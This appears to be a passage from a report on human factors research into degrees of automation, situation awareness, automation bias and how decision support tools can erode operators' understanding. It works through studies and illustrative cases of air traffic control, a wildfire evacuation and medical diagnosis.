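Designers who want to keep people in the loop can automate less of a task or a different part of it. Researchers describe this choice by the *degree of automation*, which is how much of a task the machine does. It depends on both which stages the machine covers and how far it goes within each. The table shows five degrees for the two airliners on crossing routes.

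| Degree | What the tool does | What the controller still does |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights data | Colours the northbound aircraft's label because its climb is slow | Works out what the slow climb means, chooses an instruction and gives it |
| Diagnoses | Also warns that the two aircraft will be too close in five minutes | Chooses an instruction and gives it |
| Recommends | Also proposes stopping the climb at 34,000 feet | Accepts, changes or rejects the proposal |
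| Acts unless vetoed | Sends the instruction after 20 seconds unless the controller cancels it | Has 20 seconds to object |
| Acts alone | Sends the instruction at once | Watches |

The first three are decision support.

The degree of automation is a ranking, so it doesn't measure how much more automated one system is than another. A system ranks higher if it covers a later stage or goes further within the same stage. Some pairs have no clear order. For example, one hospital system might make the whole diagnosis and leave the treatment to the physician, while another leaves the diagnosis to the physician and suggests a few treatments. The first goes further within an early stage, and the second reaches a later one.

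### Automating different parts of a task

Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, found that awareness depended heavily on which part of a task the machine took over, not just on how much was automated. They had 30 people work on a simulated dynamic control task at various levels of automation, and the automation failed several times. The levels differed in who monitored the displays, generated options, selected one and implemented it.

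During normal operation, people benefited most when the computer carried out the actions. After a failure, however, people who had not been carrying out the actions recovered less well. Perhaps they were out of practice with the controls, or had lost track of which actions the computer had already taken.

When the person and the computer generated options together, performance was significantly worse than when either did so alone. This is a problem for decision support, because Endsley's definition of it includes sharing this work. The abstract does not explain the result, but part of the reason may be that comparing two sets of options takes time. A controller who already plans to stop the northbound aircraft's climb, and then sees a suggestion to turn the eastbound one, has to evaluate both.

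The most surprising result was that people had better situation awareness and a lower workload when the computer chose among the options, though performance improved only slightly. In Endsley and Kiris's navigation experiment, by contrast, people had understood less when an expert system took over decisions.

The 1999 result complicates the conclusion, suggested by the navigation experiment, that a tool should inform people but never recommend anything. Weighing options takes attention away from watching the situation, so a tool that does some of the weighing might give its user more time to look around.

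But the result does not show that recommendations improve awareness either, because the benefit appeared when the computer made the selection. Someone who receives a recommendation still has to decide whether to accept it, and a careful user may have to do most of the weighing anyway.

In 2000 Kaber, Onal and Endsley published a study of a telerobot, a robot that a person controls from a distance. More automation tended to go with better routine performance and lower workload, but also with poorer awareness and worse manual performance after a failure. The drop in workload was the most consistent of these effects, and the gain in routine performance was the least consistent. Two of the three researchers had also worked on the general taxonomy of levels, so a difference in theory is unlikely to explain why the 1999 and 2000 studies found opposite effects on awareness.

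### The lumberjack pattern

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They found evidence that as the degree of automation rises, people and machines together perform better while the automation works, but people perform worse when it fails. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) summarises the meta-analysis and calls this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying "the higher the trees are, the harder they fall".

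Few of the original experiments reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and her colleagues ranked each experiment's conditions, once by degree of automation and once by result. They treated two results as tied unless they differed significantly. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how well two rankings agree.

Suppose an experiment compares three degrees of automation, and only the highest gives significantly better performance than the other two. All three pairs of conditions differ in automation, and in two of them the more automated condition gives better performance. Tau is then 2 ÷ √(3 × 2), or about 0.82. It would be the same whether the improvement was 5% or 50%, because tau measures only the order.

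The averages across experiments were as follows.

| Outcome | Experiments with data | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Manual performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The evidence for better routine performance is much stronger than the evidence for poorer awareness. With more automation, awareness fell in five experiments, was unaffected in four and rose in two. The average effect was only just significant (*p* = 0.049) on a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction. An ordinary two-sided test would give a *p* of about 0.10.

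The awareness figure also mixes two kinds of evidence. Some experiments measured awareness with SAGAT or a questionnaire. For others, Onnasch and her colleagues inferred poor awareness from errors, such as following wrong advice without noticing. Flach and Dekker object to this inference, and it makes the result less useful for finding out whether awareness and performance decline together.

Coding each experiment as a ranking also led to at least one puzzling result. In the meta-analysis, workload rises steeply with automation in the 1999 experiment (tau = 0.80), but Endsley and Kaber report lower workload when the computer made the selection. It is hard to see how both can be right unless workload rose sharply across the remaining levels for other reasons.

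Onnasch and her colleagues then proposed that the harm becomes serious at the boundary between analysing information and selecting an action, which in the controller's case lies between "diagnoses" and "recommends". In the six experiments that compared systems on both sides of this boundary, the average tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for manual performance after a breakdown. The researchers suggest that people remember a situation better when they have chosen their own actions, and recommend keeping operators at least partly involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a manual takeover is a serious concern.

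The −0.90 comes from only two of the six experiments, because the others did not measure manual performance after a breakdown. Both were done by the same Berlin group, which included two of the people who did the meta-analysis. Three of the six experiments had data on awareness. Two found no effect, and the average across the three is −0.24, slightly weaker than the average for all 11 experiments. So there is some evidence that crossing the boundary makes it harder to take over, but almost none that it especially harms awareness.

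The failures were also complete breakdowns, in which the automation stopped and people had to do the whole task by hand. Decision support can fail this way, as the controller's tool did when a third aircraft was approaching. It can also keep running and give bad advice, which even a person who is good at the manual task may not notice.

Even if the lumberjack pattern is real, it does not mean that less automation is better. Suppose automation fails in a proportion *p* of cases, and that moving up one degree gains *g* in each routine case and loses *l* in each failure. The move is worthwhile if

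(1 − *p*) × *g* > *p* × *l*.

If automation fails in one case in 1,000, the lower degree of automation is the better choice only when the loss in a failure is more than 999 times the routine gain. The loss could easily be that large in air traffic control, where the gain may be a few seconds of a controller's time and the loss a collision, but it probably would not be in a warehouse.

### Professional operators in realistic control rooms

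Most of the participants in the 18 experiments were students. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) point out that only four of the experiments included anyone else, and they found little sign of the lumberjack pattern in those four. Greg Jamieson, of the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, have spent about 20 years studying automation in realistic simulators of industrial plants.

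The four experiments are also weak evidence against the pattern. One had six participants, and another had three at each level of automation. With so few people, even a large effect could fail to reach significance, and the meta-analysis codes non-significant results as zero.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, analysed their own data from an experiment in which licensed crews ran procedures in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room. The experiment compared four degrees of computer help with the procedures, the lowest being manual. With more automation, crews had better situation awareness and handled failures no worse, but their workload did not fall as the trade-off model predicts.

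*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a set of slides by Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), reports a borderline difference in awareness across the four degrees of automation (*p* = 0.05), although the upward trend was large. But operators reported significantly more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased, as the lumberjack model predicts.

Wickens and colleagues object that this was not a proper test. The lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation, but in this experiment a valve in the plant failed to close while the computer system supporting the crews kept working. It would not be surprising if a working aid helped people deal with a broken valve. The experiment also had only eight crews and did not measure routine performance, and Wickens and colleagues think Jamieson and Skraaning gave too little weight to the operators' ratings.

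Wickens and colleagues' most damaging objection is to the awareness measure. After each scenario, the operators judged which of the plant's readings had been important. Wickens and colleagues argue that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. An operator with good general knowledge of the plant would also score well. In Endsley's terms, the measure may have captured the operators' mental models more than their situation models.

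In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each objection and kept their sceptical conclusion. The objection about the valve weakens the experiment as a test of the lumberjack model, but makes it more relevant to decision support that gives sound advice. The crews had a working aid and a faulty plant, and a tester would want to know whether they still understood the plant. The experiment could have measured this with SAGAT questions about the plant's actual state.

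In an earlier experiment, which Jamieson and Skraaning also describe in their slides, automated procedures made routine work faster but had no effect on performance during failures, situation awareness or workload. They advise caution about these results because most participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, and because participants worked alone and did not have to use the automated system.

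### Is the degree of automation a useful idea?

Jamieson and Skraaning wrote their 2018 paper in reply to David Kaber, Endsley's co-author on the 1999 experiment. By their account, Kaber admits that experiments on levels of automation give inconsistent results, and he wants more finely graded models. He also thinks researchers should keep the existing models for now, because they are useful and designers have nothing better. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that a model that predicts poorly is not useful, particularly to people who design safety-critical systems. They suspect that the concept of levels of automation is faulty, in which case finer grading will not help.

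Critics of levels of automation have some practical evidence. A report for the US Federal Aviation Administration described airlines that had defined levels of cockpit automation as a simple hierarchy and later dropped it. Pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions on and off separately, and the combinations do not fall into a single order. At a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

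Jamieson and Skraaning had the same difficulty with a 1998 experiment, in which two process experts and a nuclear engineer had classified six plant scenarios by how much automation each involved. When Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the classification by measuring how often the plant's automatic devices acted, how long they were active and how often operators stepped in, they could justify almost any classification, depending on the formula they used.

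This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to rate a whole control room or cockpit. It matters much less when comparing two versions of one tool, such as the controller's tool with and without its recommendations. Everyone can agree which version is more automated, so a tester can compare them without a general theory of levels.

### When automation frees attention

Experiments on driving show that automation can improve awareness, and suggest when. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (De Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014) reviews studies of two systems. Adaptive cruise control keeps a safe distance from the car ahead while the driver steers. Highly automated driving also does the steering, and the driver does not have to watch the road all the time.

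On a scale from 0 to 100, drivers rated their workload at 43.5 on average when driving manually, 38.6 with adaptive cruise control and 22.7 with high automation. With cruise control, they also completed 12% more of the small tasks researchers gave them on an in-car screen than when driving manually, and with high automation they completed 161% more. High automation therefore leaves drivers with a lot of spare attention.

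Automation freed some drivers to watch the road. In a simulator study by Ma and Kaber, drivers with adaptive cruise control answered 83% of SAGAT questions correctly, compared with 68% for manual drivers. The figures were 77% and 52% in a follow-up study. In another study, 12 people in a military convoy looked for barrels, cones and trash cans, and spotted 47% of them when the driving was automated and 39% when they drove themselves.

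Barnard and Lai gave drivers visual tasks to do in the car and tested whether they noticed things that suddenly appeared at the roadside, such as sheep or police cars. Drivers using high automation noticed them 63% of the time, compared with 77% for manual drivers. De Winter and colleagues conclude that both kinds of automation can improve awareness if drivers are motivated or instructed to look for things, but worsen it if drivers do other tasks. They did not pool the awareness results statistically, and several of the studies were very small, so the direction of these effects is more certain than their size.

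Outside experiments, nobody asks drivers to look for objects such as barrels and cones. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies of partial automation, with 1,482 participants. Partial automation steers and controls speed, but the driver must supervise it constantly. Drivers were more likely to look away from the road and do other things when the system was on. Looking away is not a measure of awareness, but a driver who is reading a message may miss a hazard on the road.

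Vasta and Biondi found no significant difference in workload between partial automation and manual driving. This does not necessarily conflict with the large drop that de Winter and colleagues report for high automation, because drivers have to supervise a partially automated system but may look away under high automation. Vasta and Biondi also included heart rate, brain activity and reaction times, which often do not match people's own reports of their workload.

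### What may explain the differences

The driving results suggest that automation's effect on awareness depends on what people do with the attention it frees. This probably explains some of the disagreement, but it cannot explain all of it, because participants had only one task in three of the experiments that Endsley worked on, and the results still differed. Awareness rose with automation in the 1999 experiment and fell in the navigation and telerobot experiments. Onnasch and her colleagues also found that the number of tasks made no clear difference across their 18 experiments, though with so few experiments they could easily have missed one.

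Another possibility is that automation affects the three levels of awareness differently. Many of the driving tests measured whether people had noticed an object, which is perception, while the loss in the navigation experiment was mainly in comprehension. A tool that makes a choice for its user could give them time to read more labels but remove the reason to work out what the labels mean. An experiment could then find a gain or a loss depending on whether it tested only perception or only comprehension.

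Expertise may also affect how much awareness is lost. Licensed operators already know how their plant works, so they may need less active involvement to understand what it is doing than students who learned their task an hour earlier. The existing studies cannot show whether this is true, because the studies of professionals and those of students also differ in task, measure of awareness and kind of failure. Researchers would have to test both groups with the same tool and the same SAGAT questions to find out.

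So a tool's level of automation is a poor guide to how it will affect its users' awareness. A controller whose tool recommends instructions may use the time saved to check climb rates, and so know more about the traffic than before. If management instead uses the tool to double the number of aircraft each controller handles, the controller no longer has that time and may know less about each aircraft.

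## Why sound recommendations can leave a weaker picture of the situation

People who work without a decision support tool have to learn about the situation before they can decide anything. With a tool, the same people can make a good decision after learning much less. Their awareness can then decline without any fault in the tool, in four steps:

1. The recommendation gives the user a conclusion without the situation behind it.
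2. The user checks that the conclusion is plausible and stops gathering information.
3. The result is good, so checking seems less necessary next time.
4. The user's ignorance stays hidden until conditions change.

People who are given a recommendation can stop gathering information early, because checking whether a conclusion is plausible takes far fewer facts than reaching it. This can happen to a busy, conscientious user as easily as to a bored one. It adds to the harm from passive processing, in which people take in information without working out what it means.

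### Two commanders and a fire

Suppose a wildfire is 6 km from the only road out of a town and is advancing towards it at 2 km/h, so it will reach the road in three hours. Evacuating the town takes two hours, so a decision support tool recommends "evacuate by road". The recommendation is sound because the plan leaves an hour's margin.

Two commanders might face this fire with the same tool. The informed commander knows the margin and that it depends on the fire's distance, its speed and the time the evacuation takes. The uninformed commander sees on the map that the road is clear and the fire is far away, and accepts the advice. Both order the evacuation at once and do equally well for the first hour.

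Then the wind strengthens and the fire speeds up to 5 km/h. It has already covered 2 km, so it is 4 km from the road and will reach it in 48 minutes, but the evacuation will take another 60 minutes.

The informed commander can see the problem as soon as the new speed comes in. The fire has 4 km to go and the evacuation needs another hour, so the fire will close the road too early if it moves faster than 4 km/h. If people leave at a steady rate, those due to leave in the last 12 minutes, a tenth of the town, will not get out. The commander has 48 minutes to send them somewhere safer, such as a large sports field.

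The uninformed commander hears the same report, but the road is still clear and the fire is still 4 km away, so "evacuate by road" looks about as plausible as it did an hour ago. If the tool recalculates only on request, this commander has no particular reason to ask. If the commander realises what is happening half an hour later, when smoke drifts over the road, the fire will be 1.5 km away, leaving 18 minutes to shelter the same tenth of the town.

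Both commanders perceived the change in the wind (Level 1). The uninformed commander did not understand what it meant for the plan (Level 2) and so did not foresee the road closing (Level 3). More readings might not have helped, because this commander did not know the speed at which the plan would fail. A display could have shown that speed, which was 3 km/h at the start and 4 km/h after an hour.

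### What accuracy scores leave out

A recommendation can be right or wrong, and the user's situation model can be good or poor, which gives four combinations.

| | Good situation model | Poor situation model |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation right | The user follows it and knows what would make it wrong | The user follows it and would not notice if it became wrong |
| Recommendation wrong | The user has a good chance of rejecting it | The user will probably follow it |

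If testers score only the tool's recommendations, they learn how often the tool is right but nothing about the user's situation model. Scoring the user's final decisions is more informative, because users with a good situation model should make better decisions when the recommendation is wrong. But when the recommendation is right, users with good and poor situation models both decide correctly, so testers can't use either score to identify users who follow a right recommendation with a poor situation model.

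If a tool is right 99% of the time, 99% of its cases are in the top row. So the more accurate a tool is, the less we can tell from its users' results about what they know. The uninformed commander had a perfect record for an hour. Then the wind changed and the advice still on the screen became wrong. The commander did nothing differently but moved from the upper right cell to the lower right one.

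### What happens when the aid is wrong for the first time

Researchers often test what users know by letting an aid work well for a while and then having it give a wrong recommendation, which many people follow. In 1996, Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka used the term automation bias for this tendency to give an automated recommendation more weight than the available evidence supports.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, had 56 engineering students look after a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a part such as a valve or sensor failed, an alarm came on, and the student had to identify the fault and order the right repair. Fourteen students worked without help, and the other 42 had an aid that diagnosed the fault. For some, the aid also recommended actions, and for others it carried them out once the student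 agreed. The readings stayed hidden until the student clicked on them, so the researchers knew which readings each student had checked.

The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly, and the students who used it got nearly 100% of those diagnoses right, compared with 91% for students without it. Then the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 18 of the 42 students followed it, although the researchers had told them it was not perfect and that they should check. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

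Of the 18 students who missed the error, 11 had opened every reading they needed, so a failure to check does not explain most of the misses. The students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it spent no more time than when the aid was right. Until then, the two groups had spent about the same time on each reading and nearly all their diagnoses had been correct, so neither measure could have been used to predict who would notice a wrong diagnosis.

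Time spent looking does not show what a person took in, so Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 88 students. They stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the aid's wrong diagnosis, and asked what the student had seen. This is close to a SAGAT freeze. Eleven students had accepted the diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the necessary readings, and four had opened them but could not report correctly what they showed. The remaining student knew the contradicting facts but followed the aid anyway, and could not clearly say why. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, 73 could recall everything they had checked.

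Three of the students who followed the aid said that the nitrogen flow was normal, although the screen showed that it was much lower. The flow would have been normal if the diagnosis had been right, so they seem to have filled in their picture of the system from the recommendation. They may have done this when they looked at the reading, or afterwards, when they had to answer the question. Three students are very few, but their answers suggest that a recommendation can replace a fact in someone's situation model as well as make them less likely to look for it.

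These errors all involved wrong advice, but the first experiment also has some evidence about what people do while the advice is sound. Over the three periods with the aid, students kept opening about 93% of the readings they needed to check a diagnosis, but they opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential. Manzey and colleagues regard this as a sensible way to save effort, and it was sensible for checking the diagnosis. It also meant that students learned less about the rest of the system, as one would expect from the argument. A commander who did the same would keep checking that the road is clear but stop asking about the wind.

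The evidence that each good result weakens checking is mixed. In the second experiment, students' trust in the aid grew as it kept being right. But 5 of 44 students followed the wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones, and 6 of 44 did after only five. Seeing the aid fail beforehand made much more difference. Only 2 of the 44 students who had already seen a failure followed the later wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not. Students who had seen a failure also kept checking more thoroughly, even though their trust recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses. A handful of successes may be enough to form a habit of light checking, or the habit may take months to develop and not show in a session of a few hours.

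Using the aid did not seem to harm the students' general knowledge. When those in the first experiment had to work without it again, they diagnosed faults as well as before. In Endsley's terms, their mental models were intact, and the weakness was in their situation models of particular faults.

Trained professionals can make the same kind of error. Manzey and colleagues describe a study by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) in which pilots dealt with ice on the wings or the tailplane. Correct advice helped the pilots, but incorrect advice made them do worse than pilots without an aid. This happened even though they could feel from the aircraft's movements that the advice was wrong. The harm was greater when the aid recommended a response than when it only identified the kind of icing. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found a similar difference in simulated military decisions. The three aids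 in the life-support experiment did not differ significantly, but with 14 students in each group, only a very large difference would have been detectable.

It is hard to say how common such errors are in real work. In two earlier studies by Bahner and colleagues, which also used a simulated life-support system, 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis in one and 75% did in the other. If the rate varies this much within a single kind of task, it probably varies even more between occupations. According to *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness*, task type was more strongly associated with people's awareness than any of the other six factors the paper covers.

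### Starting from the machine's answer

A user who keeps gathering information may still gather it in a lopsided way. Anchoring is people's tendency to stay too close to the first estimate they hear. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley argues that people anchor on an AI system's recommendation and then look for information that supports or contradicts it, which leads to confirmation bias.

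A commander without a tool might start by asking where the fire is going, while one who has just read "evacuate by road" starts with the road. Both may study the situation for ten minutes, but the one with the recommendation could spend all ten on traffic and road surfaces. A recommendation can direct attention to one part of the situation in this way whether it is right or wrong.

*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) makes a similar argument about engineers who use AI to list the ways a product could hurt someone. For a robot that cares for elderly people, the AI's list might cover collisions and mechanical failures but leave out how a person with dementia could react to the robot. Even if everything on the list is correct, engineers who start from it will easily think of more hazards of the same sort and find it harder to think of different ones. Siddique also expects them to spend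 60 to 70% of their effort checking what the AI found and the rest looking for what it missed, because checking a list has a clear end.

That percentage is Siddique's estimate, and the paper presents a theory without an experiment. It proposes that the framing of the problem and the time spent on checking combine with two other effects, which are that engineers doubt any hazard the AI did not list and managers allow less time for the work. Siddique assumes that the four effects multiply. If each left engineers with 80% of their ability to find hazards, together they would leave about 41% (0.8⁴). The result depends heavily on that assumption, and some of the effects may overlap. For example, engineers with little time would probably search less for missing hazards anyway.

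The experiments that Siddique cites support part of the argument. Green and Chen found that algorithmic recommendations anchor people's judgement even when only advisory. In a field experiment with 758 consultants, Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that AI help lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. The drop could equally come from anchoring or from consultants accepting the output without checking it. Because these findings concern judgements and results, they are better evidence that advice pulls people's answers towards it than that it narrows their picture of the situation.

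### Advice competes with the scene for attention

Absorbing written or spoken advice also takes time that the user cannot spend looking at the situation. Oveisi and Manjunatha (2026), in *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue*, tracked the eyes of 13 people as they searched a simulated building for victims. The players could see only the area near them, and the victims' health declined over time. Each player did three trials of up to 15 minutes, two of them with a language model that gave guidance on request. The researchers instructed the model to recommend where to go without giving its reasoning.

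With this guidance, players rescued more victims per step and scored about 267 points more, but they did not save significantly more victims. Players earned 10 points for a rescue and lost 10 or 20 for choosing a decoy or a dead victim, so much of the gain presumably came from avoiding these penalties. They also spent less time looking at the building and more at the chat window. The shift away from the building was less than half as large among players the researchers classed as experts. These players had done better on two tests of attention but were not experienced rescuers.

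Oveisi and Manjunatha's experiment shows that useful advice can draw people's eyes away from the situation it is about. They suggest that novices who rely on the model may lose situation awareness. That is plausible, but they did not measure awareness, and the life-support experiments with students showed that where people look is an unreliable guide to what they know. The guidance may even have improved players' knowledge of the victims' health, which the game showed only for five seconds after each request to the model. No trial included wrong advice or took the model away partway through, so the experiment could not show whether players had become dependent on it.

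### People misjudge their own awareness

People often don't notice this gap and so don't become more cautious, which makes it much more dangerous. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* cites Endsley's 2020 meta-analysis of 37 studies, which found a very poor correlation between how people rated their own awareness and how they scored on objective measures of it.

Endsley gives several reasons why people misjudge their own awareness. They get little feedback on it, sample information selectively, and do not know which facts they are missing. Awareness and outcomes are only loosely linked, so people learn little from a good result about how much they knew. During the first hour of the fire, the uninformed commander can easily feel well informed, because the commander knows where the fire is and can see the plan working. People often miss contradictory evidence when it arrives, as Debra Jones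 found with air traffic controllers.

A poor correlation means that a user's confidence is weak evidence of awareness, since some users may overrate what they know and others may underrate it. Decision support may make confidence even weaker evidence, because sound advice produces good results for both well-informed and badly informed users.

Tesla drivers illustrate the problem. The percentages Endsley quotes for better awareness and for complacency come from *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* (Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues, 2023), which is based on 103 long interviews. Each percentage is the share of drivers who raised a theme when describing their experience and the system's benefits and risks. Drivers who did not mention a theme may still have had an opinion on it. The researchers also recruited through online communities of Tesla owners, who may be unusually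 keen on the car.

The drivers' comments to Nordhoff and colleagues are more informative than the percentages. One driver spent a lot of time on Autopilot looking at other drivers and counting how many were on their phones. This driver knew more about the surroundings, but most of that knowledge was of little use for driving. The same driver admitted trusting Autopilot too much at first, until the car hit some debris on the road.

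Many of the drivers also used Full Self-Driving Beta, an unfinished system that could make mistakes at any moment. In 31 interviews, drivers said they were more ready to take over from it than from Autopilot because they had to watch it constantly. This matches Endsley's automation conundrum, which predicts that a less reliable system keeps its users better prepared to take over. Drivers also found Full Self-Driving Beta more stressful than Autopilot.

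### If the machine is better than the person

One objection is that a person's awareness hardly matters once the machine makes better decisions. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) announced a diagnostic system that asks questions and orders tests step by step, as a doctor does. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for general physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

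The comparison has limits. In *Better Than a Doctor*, an article for the Korean news site iNews24, Park Jeong-min (2026) cites TechCrunch's point that specialists or teams would normally handle cases this hard. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study was a simulation and did not establish what happens to patients. But Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes other experiments in which an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors, including on records of real emergency patients. In one case, it correctly suspected that a patient's history of lupus explained the illness. So it is reasonable to assume that the machine is better at diagnosis and ask what follows.

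A doctor who intervenes can therefore make things worse. In 100 cases like the hard ones, the system gets 83 right and 17 wrong. If doctors overturn a tenth of the right diagnoses, they lose about eight, so they have to correct about half of the wrong ones to break even. In general, they need to correct wrong diagnoses at nearly five times the rate at which they overturn right ones (83 ÷ 17). Doctors who solve 36% of such cases on their own may not correct enough of the system's errors to break even.

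Even the life-support experiment supports the objection. Students using the aid got nearly every diagnosis right when it was correct, but 43% followed it when it was wrong. If the aid is wrong in a proportion *p* of cases, and everyone who rejects a wrong diagnosis finds the right one, accuracy with the aid is about 1 − 0.43*p*. This is higher than the 91% that students achieved alone as long as *p* is below about 0.21. Students would probably check more if the aid failed that often, which would raise accuracy further.

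The objection therefore holds for a single decision if its subject will not change before anyone acts, the tool has all the relevant facts, and the tool is clearly better than the user. Classifying a stored tissue sample might be an example. A doctor might do more good by spending time on another patient than by building an independent picture of the sample.

The objection fails when conditions change in ways the tool does not track. The fire tool's advice was right when it was given, but that was no help an hour later. A better tool could take live wind readings and warn the uninformed commander at once, and Microsoft's system already gathers information as a case unfolds. As tools track more changes themselves, this reason for keeping people well informed gets weaker, though it still applies whenever a sensor fails or the tool goes offline.

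Later decisions are a harder problem for the objection, because a score for diagnoses does not measure them. Suppose a patient starts treatment on the system's advice and develops a rash that night. The doctor on duty has to work out whether the rash is a side effect, a new illness or a sign that the diagnosis was wrong. Knowing which findings supported the diagnosis and which alternatives the tests ruled out would help. The doctor could consult the system again, but only after someone realises that the rash might matter.

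People also know things that the tool doesn't. A patient may tell a nurse that they stopped taking a drug weeks ago, or the commander may hear over the radio that a bus has broken down. To use such a fact, a person has to know what the recommendation assumed. At the start of the evacuation, a commander who knows the margin is one hour can tell that a 20-minute delay is harmless but a 90-minute delay is not. A commander who knows only the recommendation has to guess, or think to enter the delay into the tool.

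Finally, someone usually has to answer for the decision. A patient deciding whether to have an operation needs to hear the reasons beforehand, and a doctor who knows only the recommendation cannot give them. Accountability is a weaker argument for awareness when the explanation can come afterwards, because a commander facing an inquiry could reconstruct the reasons from the tool's records.

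## What the person must know about the AI, and how displays and explanations supply it

The uninformed commander in the wildfire example lacked knowledge of the tool as well as the fire. If the tool recalculates only on request, a commander who knows this can ask for a new calculation when the wind strengthens, even without knowing the wind speed at which the plan would fail.

Endsley counts knowledge about the AI as part of situation awareness. In *Supporting Human-AI Teams* (2023), she says that people who work with AI need to be aware of the task (taskwork awareness), the AI system (agent awareness), and how they and the AI share the work (teamwork awareness).

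### The task, the AI and the division of work

The table gives an example of each at every level. The examples are set one hour into the evacuation, when the fire has just sped up to 5 km/h and people need another hour to leave.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task | The fire is 4 km from the road and moving at 5 km/h | It is moving faster than the plan allows | It will reach the road in 48 minutes |
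| The AI | The tool last calculated an hour ago, with a fire speed of 2 km/h | Its advice is out of date | It will go on displaying "evacuate by road" until someone asks for a new calculation |
| The division of work | The tool plans the evacuation, and the commander has to request updates | Nobody is checking whether the plan still works | If the road closes, the commander will have to find shelters, because the tool plans only evacuations |

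Knowing about the AI can partly make up for not knowing about the task. For example, a fire commander who realises that the AI's advice is old can ask for new advice. This works only while the tool is running and there is time to consult it. Otherwise, the commander needs to know about the fire itself.

In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley says users should be able to find out an AI system's present and likely performance, its current mode, its goals and what it is about to do. She also wants designers to display where the system's information comes from and how much confidence each assessment deserves.

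A single confidence figure may not be enough. The National Academies describe a scheme by Endsley and Jones in which uncertainty can enter at each level of awareness and again at the decision. In the fire, a wind sensor may be faulty (Level 1), the tool may have mistaken smouldering ground for the fire's front (Level 2), or its forecast of the spread may be poor (Level 3). Even if all three are right, the evacuation may fail because of a car crash. A display that shows only "80% confident" does not help the commander decide whether to check the sensor, the map or the traffic.

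### Why learning systems are harder to know

Older automation was often confusing, but it followed rules that engineers had written and somebody could look up. Endsley points out that a system that learns from data has no such rules to inspect, and even its developers may not know which features of a situation it relies on. Users have to build a mental model of it from experience, and that model is often wrong. She cites Druce and colleagues, who found that people hold on to inaccurate models of AI even after being corrected.

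This opacity matters most when someone uses the system in conditions unlike those in its training data. If a fire tool was trained only on forest fires, its forecast for a grassland fire may look normal. The commander would have to know what was in the training data to see a reason to doubt it.

Learning systems can also change, which can make a person's past experience with them misleading. Suppose a commander has noticed that the tool overestimates how fast fires move at night, and allows for this by assuming a slower speed. If an update corrects the fault and nobody tells the commander, he or she will keep making the allowance and underestimate the fire's speed.

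Fluent language can hide uncertainty in the data behind it. People normally judge information by its source and age, and by whether it is noisy or conflicts with other data. A map with gaps looks uncertain, but a well-written paragraph based on that map may not, because the writing can be equally smooth whether the data are good or bad. Endsley cites a test from early 2023 in which ChatGPT wrote false accounts for 80 of 100 topics known for misinformation, as confidently as it wrote accurate answers.

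That percentage describes a system that its maker has long since replaced, and some of Endsley's remarks on AI's abilities are also out of date. She wrote that ChatGPT could only rephrase information in its database and predict the likeliest next words, and she cited its maker's website for the claim that it had no reasoning or creativity. Leading systems now work through unfamiliar problems in many steps, as Microsoft's diagnostic system does. Endsley concluded from AI's lack of intelligence that it would not take over whole tasks, and that argument no longer holds. Many chatbots also link to their sources now, which restores one of the cues she said was missing.

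Her points about opacity, change and fluency survive, because none of them depends on AI being unintelligent.

### Transparency during the work, explanations afterwards

Transparency means showing, during use, what a system is doing, what it relies on and what it predicts. Explainability means giving reasons for its output, usually afterwards. The National Academies connect transparency to the user's picture of the current situation, and explainability to the user's mental model of the system.

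With the fire tool, a line on the screen such as "last wind reading: 60 minutes ago" provides transparency and immediately corrects the commander's situation model. After the fire, a trainer might explain that the tool gives great weight to wind speed and little to the dryness of the grass. This explanation improves the commander's mental model for the next fire.

The two can overlap. If a commander has half an hour to choose a plan, an explanation can affect the decision directly. The National Academies think this is rare in fast military work, where people have no time to absorb long explanations. As explanations, early expert systems printed the whole chain of rules they had applied. Some researchers call such explanations soliloquies because they contain far more than the user wants.

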